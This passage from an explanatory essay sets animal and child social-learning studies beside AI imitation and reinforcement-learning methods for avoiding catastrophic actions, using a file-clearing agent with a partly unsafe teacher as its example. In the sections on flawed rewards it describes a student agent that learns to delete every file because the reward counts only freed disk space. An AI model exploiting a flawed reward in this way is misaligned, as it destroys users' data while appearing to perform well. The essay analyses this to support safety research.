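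Each demonstrator then ate a food that was new to the observer, one cinnamon and the other cocoa, and the two met the observer together. Over the next 18 hours the observer could eat either food. If the illness had damaged its trust in the demonstrator it had followed before falling ill, it should have eaten less of that demonstrator's new food. Agee and Monfils found no such difference, so the 18 rats had gone on learning from that demonstrator. They had linked the illness to the food, because in a final test they strongly avoided the flavour they had eaten before it.

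That may be reasonable, since the demonstrator had eaten the same food and stayed healthy, giving an observer little reason to think it a poor judge. But observers did eat more of the food recommended by whichever of the two demonstrators they had learned from most recently. This effect was clear in the 18 rats that had been ill and absent in the six that had not, although a direct comparison of the groups found no significant difference. Observers spent about the same time sniffing and grooming each demonstrator, so the recent one had not received more attention.

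A separate experiment tested whether illness reduces reliance on social learning in general. It used 12 observer rats, half of which became ill after eating a demonstrated food. Each rat then met a demonstrator that had eaten cinnamon chow, either the same one as before or the other one, and chose between cinnamon and cocoa. The ill rats followed the demonstrator as much as the healthy ones did.

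This result is much weaker than the one about individual demonstrators. Each combination of conditions had only three rats, and Agee and Monfils calculated that they would need about 150 to reliably detect even the largest effect in their data. Cinnamon was always the demonstrated food, so they also could not confirm that the rats had learned any preference from the demonstrator. A single illness may also be too little to change a habit that usually helps rats.

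The size of the loss determines how much one bad outcome should matter. Suppose the file agent has seen its teacher act unsafely once in 50 tasks, so it estimates q at 0.02. If a bad deletion is worth −10, this estimate is below the limit of 0.036, and the agent should copy. One more bad deletion raises the estimate to 2 in 51, or 0.039, and the agent should learn alone. If a bad deletion were worth only −1, the limit would be 0.2 and the agent should keep copying. An agent that responded as the rats did would avoid the folder involved and keep trusting the teacher in both cases.

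### Other animals' misfortunes

A learner could avoid the bad outcome altogether if it noticed what happened to the teacher. Researchers have tested whether rats avoid a food when the rat that ate it is sick. They include the psychologist Bennett Galef, who reviewed research on animals' food choices with Kevin Laland in *Social Learning in Animals* (2005). Agee and Monfils report that, in several studies, sick rats passed on a preference for the food they had eaten as effectively as healthy rats did. Kuan and Colwill found that rats that met a sick rat and a healthy one together preferred the healthy one's food, but Galef and Whiskin could not reproduce the result.

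Rats acquire these preferences regardless of how the demonstrator is feeling, which helps explain the failure. Observers learn equally well under anaesthesia, and they need no live companion if they smell the food together with carbon disulphide. Behaviour cloning also ignores how the teacher's actions turned out.

Rats can respond to a companion's shock when they have had the same shock themselves. Masuda and Aou (2009), in *Social Transmission of Avoidance Behavior under Situational Change*, gave some rats an electric shock in a dark compartment, which rats normally like to enter. Days later, each subject watched a partner enter the compartment, receive a shock and come back. The 16 subjects that had been shocked there before then waited longer to go in than they had when alone half an hour earlier. The 12 that had never been shocked went in as readily as before.

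A partner could also make rats less cautious. In an earlier stage, with the shocks switched off, previously shocked rats entered the compartment much sooner when they had a partner, especially one that had never been shocked. The compartment was safe by then, so following the partner was useful. If the compartment had still been dangerous, a partner that didn't know about the shocks would have led them into danger.

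### Working out success from behaviour

A learner can often see what others do but not what rewards they get. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) studied this with an online game. Players steered markers around a screen where a hidden, slowly drifting spot gave a reward. Each player could see everyone's movements but only their own reward.

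In a game played by 682 people in groups of up to six, playing with others helped. People playing alone scored 0.17 on average in the second half of the game, where constant success would be 1, and those in groups of six scored 0.23. In groups of six, simulated players that copied someone at random or drifted towards the middle of the group stayed below 0.2. Those that headed for anyone who had stopped moving did better, because people tend to stay where they are being rewarded. The real players moved about half as fast when they were earning rewards.

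A smaller experiment put 28 people among four computer-controlled players. When participants were earning nothing, they tended to move towards players that had stopped, but they didn't do so when they were earning something. They were combining a judgement of the others' success with their own dissatisfaction.

The inference follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a player is on the rewarding spot a fifth of the time, stops 90 percent of the time there and stops 2 percent of the time elsewhere. A player who has stopped is then on the rewarding spot with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.016), or about 0.92. If players also stop 30 percent of the time elsewhere, the probability falls to 0.43. Something similar happened when Hawkins and colleagues tested 454 people with noisier rewards. Players settled for lower scores, so their stopping was weaker evidence of success, and the advantage of larger groups appeared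 to shrink.

This inference fails when a partly unsafe teacher doesn't notice the harm it does. The file agent's teacher then moves on to the next task just as it would after a successful clear-out, so watching it doesn't change the estimate of q. A teacher that stops, searches and restores a file from a backup gives the learner much more evidence.

### Algorithms that leave the teacher

AI researchers have built similar comparisons into reinforcement learning. The simplest method makes no comparison in each situation and just lets the teacher's influence fade. Schmitt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in 2018 under the name kickstarting. The student acts for itself, and training minimises

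L_RL + λH(π_T, π_S), where H(π_T, π_S) = −Σ π_T(a|s) log π_S(a|s).

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the student earns more reward. H is smallest when the student's action probabilities match the teacher's, and λ sets how strongly training favours that match. Developers lower λ towards zero on a schedule, or train many students with different values and keep the settings that work best. On 30 simulated tasks, a student with several specialist teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and finished with a score 42 percent higher.

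The earlier teacher archives 80 percent of old logs and deletes the rest. If the reward is 1 for archiving and −10 for deleting, the student that minimises the combined loss deletes 10 percent of the time at λ = 10, 1.7 percent at λ = 1 and about 0.2 percent at λ = 0.1. Lowering λ reduces deletions by weakening the teacher's influence. But λ is the same in every situation, so lowering it weakens that influence just as fast for routine backups as for dangerous deletions.

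Robust Policy Improvement decides situation by situation. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, designed it for a learner with several imperfect teachers, which they call oracles. For each oracle and for the learner, the algorithm estimates the value V(s), meaning the average total reward from situation s onwards under that policy. It trains five separate networks to make each estimate and treats their disagreement, σ(s), as a measure of uncertainty. If k is the policy with the highest estimated value, the standard that the learner must meet is

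f(s) = V_learner(s) if σ_k(s) > Γ, and V_k(s) otherwise.

Training strengthens actions that lead to more than f(s). Where an oracle has the highest value and the estimate is reliable enough, training pushes the learner to do at least as well as that oracle. Elsewhere, it compares the learner with its own past performance, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The threshold Γ is 0.5.

The rule suits the teacher described earlier, which was good at routine work and bad at clear-outs. If the estimates were accurate, f(s) would come from the teacher on routine tasks and from the learner on clear-outs, which was the best way to divide the work.

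The algorithm gets its estimates by letting the oracles act. In each round the learner starts a task, and at a random point the algorithm picks a policy to finish it. It compares V + σ for each oracle with V − σ for the learner and picks the highest, so uncertainty counts in an oracle's favour. Suppose the teacher has done three clear-outs without an accident, which would happen 34 percent of the time if it were unsafe in 30 percent of them. The algorithm might now estimate the teacher's value at 0.7 with σ = 0.6, and the learner's at 0.6 with σ = 0.1. Because the teacher's σ is above Γ, the learner's own value sets the training standard. But the teacher's V + σ is 1.3 and the learner's V − σ is 0.5, so the algorithm hands the next clear-out to the teacher to find out more. This is sensible in a simulator, but on real files it means running a dangerous policy because the risk is uncertain.

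Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and closing a drawer, with three oracles for each. It earned the highest return on all eight, ahead of pure reinforcement learning, pure imitation and three methods that combined them. On the pole task it reached a return of 645 with all three oracles and less than 600 with any single oracle. Taking uncertainty into account when choosing which policy should act improved results by 40 percent overall. The oracles were ordinary policies that had not finished training, so their mistakes were clumsy, whereas a partly unsafe teacher's would be destructive. The robots were also simulated, so they could start again after failing.

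Teacher-student shared control, which Xue and colleagues published in 2023, compares values while the student is acting. The teacher takes over in situation s if

V_T(s) − Σ π_S(a|s)Q_T(s, a) > ε,

where Q_T(s, a) is the expected reward if the student takes action a and the teacher carries on from there. The left side is the amount the student's next step is expected to lose compared with the teacher's. Earlier methods intervened whenever the student's action differed from the teacher's, which stopped a student from improving on a poor teacher.

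With the 80/20 teacher and the rewards above, V_T = 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. A beginner that deletes half the time has a value of −4.5, so the teacher takes over. A student that deletes only 5 percent of the time has a value of 0.45 and keeps control, even though it often disagrees with the teacher. In simulated driving and other control tasks, students trained this way earned more reward in new test environments than their imperfect teachers.

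By 2025, researchers were using similar rules to train language models to reason. KDRL combined a reward for correct answers with a pull towards a teacher model, and tested both weakening the pull over time and applying it only to wrong answers. AMPO used solutions from several teacher models only when the student's own attempts had failed. It improved on reinforcement learning alone by about 4 percent in mathematics and 12 percent on other kinds of problem. AMPO's student is thus a conditional social learner, and it can safely try mathematics problems on its own first because a wrong answer does no damage.

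### When outcomes give the wrong answer

Each of these methods relies on harm appearing in the outcomes soon enough and often enough to change an average. If a teacher has q = 0.01 and a bad deletion is worth −100, the teacher's true value is −0.01, well below the 0.6 from learning alone. Yet the teacher has a 61 percent chance of completing its first 50 tasks without an accident, and its observed average would then be a perfect 1. Uncertainty estimates like those in Robust Policy Improvement may not help, because five networks trained on the same accident-free record can agree and all be wrong.

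When the accident comes, the average drops to −0.98 and the agent leaves, too late to save the files. An agent that relies on averages can also leave a good teacher. A teacher with q = 0.001 is worth about 0.9 but has a 5 percent chance of an accident in its first 50 tasks. After one such accident, the agent would need to see about 250 clean tasks to bring the teacher's average back above 0.6, which it can't do if it has stopped watching.

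Even common harms are harder to learn from when they are delayed. The rats became ill soon after eating a distinctive food, which made the cause easy to identify. But a developer may not need a deleted file until a year later, after thousands of other actions. Many reinforcement-learning systems also give less weight to later rewards. With a discount of 1 percent per task, a loss of 100 that appears 500 tasks later counts as 0.66, less than the gain from one good task. Losses that appear after training has ended are not counted at all.

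When harm is irreversible, the agent cannot try the action, see the result and then decide. A guppy that takes the long route wastes some energy and can take the short one next time. The file agent may not have evidence that it should leave the teacher until it has lost the only copy of a file, so it may need to ask for help before acting.

Rewards that don't measure the harm are worse, because more experience makes the agent more confident in the wrong choice. Suppose the reward measures freed disk space, with 1 for deleting a log and 0.6 for archiving it. The 80/20 teacher then scores 0.68. A student that learns to delete everything scores 1, so Robust Policy Improvement would rate it above its teacher, even though it had stopped imitating the teacher by giving up archiving, the safer action. If the reward were the same for both actions, a student trained with kickstarting would keep deleting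 20 percent of the time for as long as λ stayed above zero. A flawed reward causes a related problem under a KL penalty.

Developers can fix some of this by deciding in advance what counts as harm, although this only works for harms that someone has thought of. For example, they could assign the loss of −100 to any deletion of a file with no backup, whether or not anyone has missed the file yet. Every such deletion would then affect the average immediately, even if no one ever needed the file.

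They could also let the teacher work on a disposable copy of the files, then compare the copy with the original. A loss that would otherwise be irreversible becomes an ordinary bad result, so the agent can run the 755 clean trials that the stricter limit on q requires. But the copy must contain nothing that leads back to the originals, as something in the test area did in the September accident.

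## Using uncertainty to stop, ask or copy

To ask for help before acting, an agent must recognise that it is uncertain. Many animals respond to uncertainty by copying instead. In *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals*, Arbon, Boogert and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with fringe-lipped bats, which listen for their prey. Researchers taught each bat that a new sound meant food. The sound led to food every time for some bats and only half the time for others. Each bat was near another that was feeding in response to a different, reliable sound. The bats with the unreliable sound were more likely to learn the other bat's sound and switch to it.

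Copying when uncertain works if others know more. Arbon and colleagues also cite whooping cranes, which rely less on others during migration as they gain experience. But when the world changes very fast, as in Rogers' model, other animals become unreliable teachers too.

A learner with a partly unsafe teacher can have this problem even in a stable world. The bats had reason to doubt only their own sound, but a file agent that finds an unfamiliar kind of folder may doubt both itself and its teacher. Doubt about itself raises p, its estimate of the chance that its own attempt is unsafe, which favours copying. Doubt about the teacher raises q, its estimate of the chance that the teacher's act is unsafe, which favours learning alone. If p and q are both high, an agent that copies when uncertain may only be choosing the less harmful of two bad options.

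### Copying, asking and abstaining

An uncertain learner can copy, ask someone or do nothing. Let r be the chance that the adviser's answer is unsafe, h the penalty for asking and s the value of doing nothing.

| Response | Average result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | (1 − q)b − qL | The teacher is safe enough in this situation |
| Ask | (1 − r)b − rL − h | Someone can answer in time, and more safely than the teacher would act |
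| Abstain | s | Doing nothing is harmless |

With b = 1, h = 0.2 and s = 0, asking is better than abstaining only if r is below 0.8/11, or about 0.073, when L = 10, and below about 0.008 when L = 100. If the adviser is careless enough that r is above the limit, the agent should leave the files alone.

Meerkat pups abstain in this way. According to Arbon and colleagues, they won't touch unfamiliar food that a human offers, but will try it if they see adult meerkats eating it. Missing one meal rarely harms a pup, and the file agent can usually leave a folder for later. Other learners have no safe default. A car cannot safely stop in the fast lane, and a server with a full disk may crash if nobody clears the old logs.

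In most of the algorithms below, the learner asks the teacher itself, so r equals q. Asking then prevents the learner's mistakes in copying but not the teacher's own mistakes. Different papers call the teacher a demonstrator, mentor, expert or advisor.

### Acting only where the models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator for a world that never resets, such as that of a driving agent with only one car. The imitator starts with a set of models of the teacher, each giving a probability to every action in every situation. Whenever the teacher acts, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the models that predicted the action well.

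The imitator then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These minimums add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the teacher to act.

For an old log file, the imitator might have these three models:

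| Model's weight | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.37 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 50% |

With α = 0.05, the imitator drops the last model because its weight of 0.03 is less than 0.05 times the total weight of 1. It then archives the file with probability 0.8, deletes it with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.1. With α = 0.01, it would keep all three models and ask with probability 0.4. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious because it keeps more of the unlikely models.

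Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator asks less and less often. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step, |A| the number of possible actions and w the starting weight of the true model of the teacher, then

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all future steps. The sum could not be finite if θ stayed above some fixed level, so questions must become rare, although they may never end. They also proved that the true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

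They illustrated the method with an imaginary travel agency whose three clients want restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The clients leave if the pattern of recommendations clearly differs from what they want. The imitator had about half a million models of the employee who normally handles these clients, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4 percent of those.

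That is much better than the proof guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step of any realistic run. But the chance that the true model ever drops out is at most about five in a billion.

### How far caution limits harm

The minimum rule protects the learner in a simple way. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the teacher would. If the teacher would take an action with probability m, the imitator's total probability of taking it, including when it asks, is at most

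m + θm = (1 + θ)m.

For the log file, θ is 0.1. If the teacher deletes the file 20 percent of the time, the imitator can delete it at most 22 percent of the time. In fact, it does so 12 percent of the time. It deletes the file on its own in 10 percent of cases. It asks the teacher in another 10 percent, and the teacher deletes the file in 20 percent of those, which adds the remaining 2 percent.

Small increases in the probability of each action can multiply when harm depends on a long sequence of actions. With θ at 0.1 throughout, a sequence of 100 actions could be up to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely as under the teacher. Cohen and colleagues proved a general bound for such events, which approaches zero as the teacher's own chance of causing the event approaches zero. But the bound falls so slowly that, in the travel agency, it is informative only if the teacher's chance is below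 about e to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹. The proof mainly shows that safe imitation is possible without resets, and it is of little use for calculating a particular system's risk.

It also assumes that one of the imitator's models matches the teacher exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. If no model predicts that the teacher checks for pointers before clearing a folder, the models can all predict the same action even though the teacher would never take it.

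A partly unsafe teacher is a problem even when all the assumptions hold. In the log example, the imitator at first deletes less often than its teacher because two leading models disagree. As it sees more of the teacher's work, it drops the 90/10 model and ends up deleting 20 percent of the time. The imitator was cautious because it was uncertain what the teacher would do, so as it learns, it loses that caution and picks up the teacher's bad habit. Such an imitator can also serve as the reference in a KL penalty, where it would have the same habit.

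### Surviving every round

Most learning algorithms aim for low average regret, where regret is the gap between the learner's results and those of a benchmark. But an average per task doesn't show the risk that builds up over many tasks.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees a situation x in each round and either acts or asks the teacher. The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its regret is the teacher's product minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

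The agent has to infer something about new situations from old ones. If m(x) is the teacher's action in situation x, Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ G‖x − x′‖

for some constant G. In other words, applying what the teacher did in a similar situation x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most G times the distance between the two situations. They call this local generalisation.

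Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds will almost certainly cause catastrophe in the worst case. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide a line of possible situations into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action in one section gives no clue about the next, so the agent must guess in any section it hasn't asked about.

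With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and G = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions still knows nothing about at least nine-tenths of the sections. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and each wrong guess adds an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while the teacher is certain to avoid it.

The agent can do much better if it knows that the teacher follows a fairly simple rule. Plaut and colleagues assume that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class qualifies if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes any sequence of situations can force on a learner. It also qualifies if it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated on a few hand-picked cases. The VC dimension is the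 largest number of situations for which the class includes every possible combination of two actions. For example, the class of rules that delete logs older than some fixed age and keep the rest has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule deletes a newer log and keeps an older one.

Their algorithm gives a weight to each policy in an approximation of the policy class, and updates the weights by asking the teacher at random times. In each round, one of these policies proposes an action. The agent finds the most similar past situation in which the teacher, when asked, took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the teacher again. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each one can be. As the number of rounds grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero.

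### When an action changes the future

In that model, the agent and the teacher are compared on the same sequence of situations, so the agent's earlier actions don't affect the standard it must meet. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low forever. An agent that cannot ask for help has no way to tell which action is which. If researchers compared an agent in Hell with the teacher only from the agent's current position onwards, the agent would seem to be doing perfectly well, because no action there could improve its reward.

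The 2025 paper instead runs the agent and the teacher separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. If each step earns a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell while its teacher goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1 after T steps. Plaut and colleagues proved that, with an algorithm very similar to the earlier one, the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe also stays close to the teacher's path, so it collects nearly as much reward.

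Progress can be extremely slow, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on average regret and on the share of steps when the agent asks a question both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T steps. Reducing this factor to a tenth takes 10,000 steps when n is 1 and 10²² steps when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions.

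The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. In the September accident, under a measure based on names and sizes, the folder would have looked similar to many that were safe to clear, so the agent wouldn't have asked. A measure that included where each folder led might have prevented the accident, but someone would have had to know that this mattered.

These guarantees are also relative to the teacher. A teacher that avoids catastrophe on 95 percent of tasks has only a 0.006 chance of avoiding it on all of 100 tasks. An agent that was certain to cause catastrophe would therefore have a regret of only 0.006. Plaut and colleagues recognise this and argue that high-stakes uses should have a teacher that is almost always safe. If there isn't one, they suggest it may be better not to use AI for the task.

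Asking can even steer the agent towards the tasks a teacher handles least safely. The teacher described earlier was safe on routine work and unsafe on 30 percent of clear-outs. Clear-outs are rarer and more varied, so the agent will probably ask more questions about them. If it hands 50 clear-outs to this teacher, it should expect about 15 unsafe acts.

### Stopping partway through a task

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, consider an agent that has nobody to ask while it works and must decide for itself when to stop. It has recordings of the teacher's situations and actions in a training environment. It also has recordings from a test environment, where actions may have different consequences, but these show only the situations the teacher passed through, not the actions it took. For example, a self-driving car might learn from fully instrumented cars in one city and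 have only dashcam footage from another.

Goel and colleagues want the agent to meet two conditions, for a small number ε:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, the agent stops before the end of a task with probability at most ε.
- **Soundness:** in the test environment, the agent's expected cost before it stops exceeds the teacher's over the same period by at most ε.

An agent that always stops is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but possibly dangerous.

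The SeqRejectron algorithm first finds every policy in a given class that matches all the recorded actions. It chooses one of these to control the agent and a few others to act as validators. The agent stops as soon as any validator would take a different action. If every matching policy were a validator, even a very implausible one could stop the agent. With too few validators, the agent might continue after its policy departs from the teacher's.

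A small number of validators is enough. Suppose an opponent chooses a policy at random from some distribution, and the algorithm draws K validators from the same distribution. Since all K + 1 policies come from the same distribution, the opponent's policy is no more likely than any other to be the first to disagree with the agent's policy on any recorded test journey. The chance that it disagrees strictly before every validator is therefore at most 1/(K + 1).

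About 1/ρ validators are enough to keep this chance below ρ. With ρ = 0.05, 20 validators give a chance of at most 1/21, or 0.048. The opponent's distribution is unknown, but there is a good reply to every distribution. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there is therefore a single random way of choosing validators that works against every matching policy, including the teacher's. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of policies. The full algorithm combines several such sets to make a bad draw unlikely.

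Validators need a different test if policies are random, because two policies may differ slightly at every step. For probabilities p and p′, Goel and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance,

1 − Σ √(p(a)p′(a)),

and stop when the total for any validator exceeds a threshold. The distance between an 80/20 policy and a 90/10 policy is about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent would stop at the tenth log file. If a validator never deleted, its distance from the 80/20 policy would be 0.106, and the agent would stop at the first.

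The researchers tested a simplified version on a simulated moon lander. In each of 20 trials, the agent had complete recordings of 30 flights in still air and partial recordings of 30 flights in wind. The partial recordings showed the lander's movements but not the teacher's actions. With three validators and a suitable threshold, the agent rarely handed over control in still air but reliably did so in wind.

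### Agreement about a harmful act

SeqRejectron treats the teacher as the standard to match, whether or not the teacher is good. If a recording shows the teacher clearing a folder without checking its pointers, every policy that matches the recording does the same. The validators therefore all agree, and the agent carries on. More recordings make this worse, because they eliminate the remaining policies that would have checked.

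A completeness requirement can even prevent the agent from avoiding the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher does something unsafe in 5 percent of training tasks, an agent that stopped before each unsafe act would stop in 5 percent of tasks, violating a requirement that it stop in at most 1 percent. Soundness doesn't help, because a sound agent can still do as badly as the teacher.

The agent may also stop too late. Soundness counts only the costs before the agent stops, so it doesn't count harm that appears later. Goel and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that hands control to the teacher, and they count the costs until the end of the task. This matters if the agent has already put the system in a state from which even a good teacher can't recover. This approach still counts only harm that the costs include, and a teacher that finishes the clear-out unsafely still passes.

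### A safe but unskilled adviser

An agent can surpass a teacher that is safe but not very skilled. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with a simple trap. In one world, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it gets 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot find out safely, so no algorithm can guarantee good results in both.

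Kosoy lets the agent hand any decision to an adviser, then observe what the adviser does and what happens. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every situation it must have a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. It can otherwise be mediocre, and even an adviser that acts at random can qualify if all the available actions are safe.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it. Before taking an action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser never does anything unsafe. If not, the agent lets the adviser decide.

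Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, whereas Cohen, Plaut and their co-authors compare the learner with the teacher. In Kosoy's setting, an adviser that chose at random between archiving, backing up and skipping a file could teach the agent which actions are safe, and the agent could then learn from rewards which of them is best.

The guarantee is useful only when the agent plans very far ahead. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its discount factor γ approaches 1, and the bound on the share of reward it loses shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4). But the bound grows with the number of hypotheses N as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, N^1.5 is 1,000, so even ignoring the other factors, the agent must plan about 10¹² steps ahead before the bound rules out losing all the reward.

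### A trap that the teacher almost never enters

Cohen raised with Kosoy the harder case of a teacher who enters a trap with a probability of only 10⁻⁹. Kosoy agreed that the delegative algorithm then places no limit on the agent's own chance of entering it. The algorithm treats any action the teacher might take as safe, however unlikely. If deleting files frees the most disk space and earns the highest reward, the agent could regularly delete files even if the teacher had only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so.

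The imitator that Cohen and his co-authors designed would not do this. If the teacher's chance of entering the trap is 10⁻⁹ on every task, the imitator's is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, because θ cannot exceed 1. Over a million tasks, that adds up to at most 0.2 percent, as long as the true model stays among the leading ones. To set α low enough, the programmers only need a reasonable guess about the true model's starting weight. They don't need to know about the trap or how often the teacher enters it.

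Kosoy replied that the method could be extended to an adviser that sometimes acts unsafely, if it does so much less often than it takes the best action. But the strongest guarantee would then require the designer to know the probabilities of both kinds of action. Kosoy said that a delegative agent needs stronger assumptions than an imitator because it aims to do nearly as well as possible, while an imitator only has to match its teacher.

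Neither approach makes a seriously unsafe teacher safe to follow. If the teacher has a 5 percent chance of making a harmful deletion, the imitator will eventually match that rate and average −4.05 per task when L = 100. The delegative agent may do even worse, because it would count those deletions as evidence of safety.

In file maintenance, a developer could make an adviser safe by removing its permission to delete anything. A delegative agent that knew this would never delete files on its own either, since the adviser could not delete files under any hypothesis. It could still learn when to archive and when to make backups, but it would leave the files that should be deleted. The guarantee of nearly optimal results would no longer apply, because the adviser could not take the best action for those files. The agent would have to ask someone with permission to delete them, and the safety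 of the deletions would then depend on that person's judgement.

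## Judging whom to copy

An agent that hands a risky deletion to someone else needs to know whether that person will do it safely. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental abilities for guarding against misinformation from others. They describe this vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. Pedestrians on a crowded street trust each other enough to walk close together, but each still watches where the others are going, usually without being aware of it.

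Informants can mislead a listener by mistake or on purpose. Sperber and colleagues consider deception the greater problem, because other people are mistaken no more often than the listener and know things the listener doesn't, but rarely share exactly the same interests. The file agent has to consider both possibilities too. Its teacher might delete the wrong folder because it missed a pointer or because it aimed only to free disk space.

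### Children who keep track of mistakes

Psychologists study children's trust by having a child watch two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two people then give different made-up names for an object the child has never seen, and the researchers note whom the child asks and whose answer the child accepts. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) ran three such experiments with 119 preschoolers. Four-year-olds preferred the person who had been right, but three-year-olds showed no preference. Both age groups preferred someone who knew the names to someone who did not.

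Real teachers are usually right about some things and wrong about others. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) therefore tested 41 children with informants who were right about some of four objects. The table shows the share of trials in which children accepted the more accurate informant's name for a new object. Guessing would give 50 percent.

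| Accuracy of the two informants | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

The three-year-olds chose the more accurate informant only when that informant had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that children of this age distrust anyone who has made a single error, while four-year-olds compare how often each person is wrong. In a second experiment with 57 children, four-year-olds also believed an informant who was right 75 percent of the time over one who was right 25 percent.

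Children take longer to learn finer comparisons, such as which informant was less wrong. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combines four studies of 374 children who made this comparison. Four-year-olds identified the better informant 49 percent of the time and seven-year-olds 88 percent. Even the seven-year-olds accepted the better informant's new answers only 59 percent of the time.

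If the file agent followed the three-year-olds' rule, it would treat a teacher that makes one bad deletion in 1,000 tasks the same as one that always deletes. Counting errors is better, but it ignores how bad each error is. Suppose two teachers each do 50 tasks, and each task without an error is worth 1. The first teacher makes one bad deletion, and the second makes five small slips worth −0.5 each. An agent that counts errors prefers the first teacher. If the deletion is worth −10, the first teacher averages 0.78 per task and the second averages 0.85. If the deletion is worth −100, the first teacher averages −1.02.

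Scoring a teacher also takes knowledge the learner may lack. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* points out that a child needs both a record of what someone has said and an independent way to check whether it was true. Children can judge someone who calls a spoon a duck because they already know what a spoon is. Likewise, the file agent can grade its teacher on routine backups, but those grades may be poor evidence of how well the teacher handles clear-outs, where the agent most needs help.

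Children partly allow for differences between tasks. According to Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), children as young as three will ask a person who is good at naming toys what a toy is called, and take a broken toy to a person who is good at fixing them. But young children also expect nice people to be knowledgeable, and vice versa.

### When familiarity outweighs accuracy

Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, tested whether children would turn away from a teacher they knew. They showed 61 children aged three to five films of their own preschool or kindergarten teacher and a teacher from another class or site. At first, all the age groups preferred the familiar teacher's answers. The children then watched one of the two teachers misname four everyday objects. When the familiar teacher made the mistakes, acceptance of her answers about new objects changed as follows:

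| Age | Before her mistakes | After her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 66% | 57% |
| Four | 68% | 52% |
| Five | 79% | 15% |

Only the five-year-olds clearly switched to the stranger. The younger children had noticed the mistakes, since every child named all four objects correctly. Three-year-olds correctly answered 67 percent of questions about the two teachers' accuracy right after the familiar teacher's mistakes, but only 27 percent after four more trials. Corriveau and Harris suggest that the children misremembered events that did not fit their view of the teacher. A learner with this bias loses the evidence that it should stop copying the teacher.

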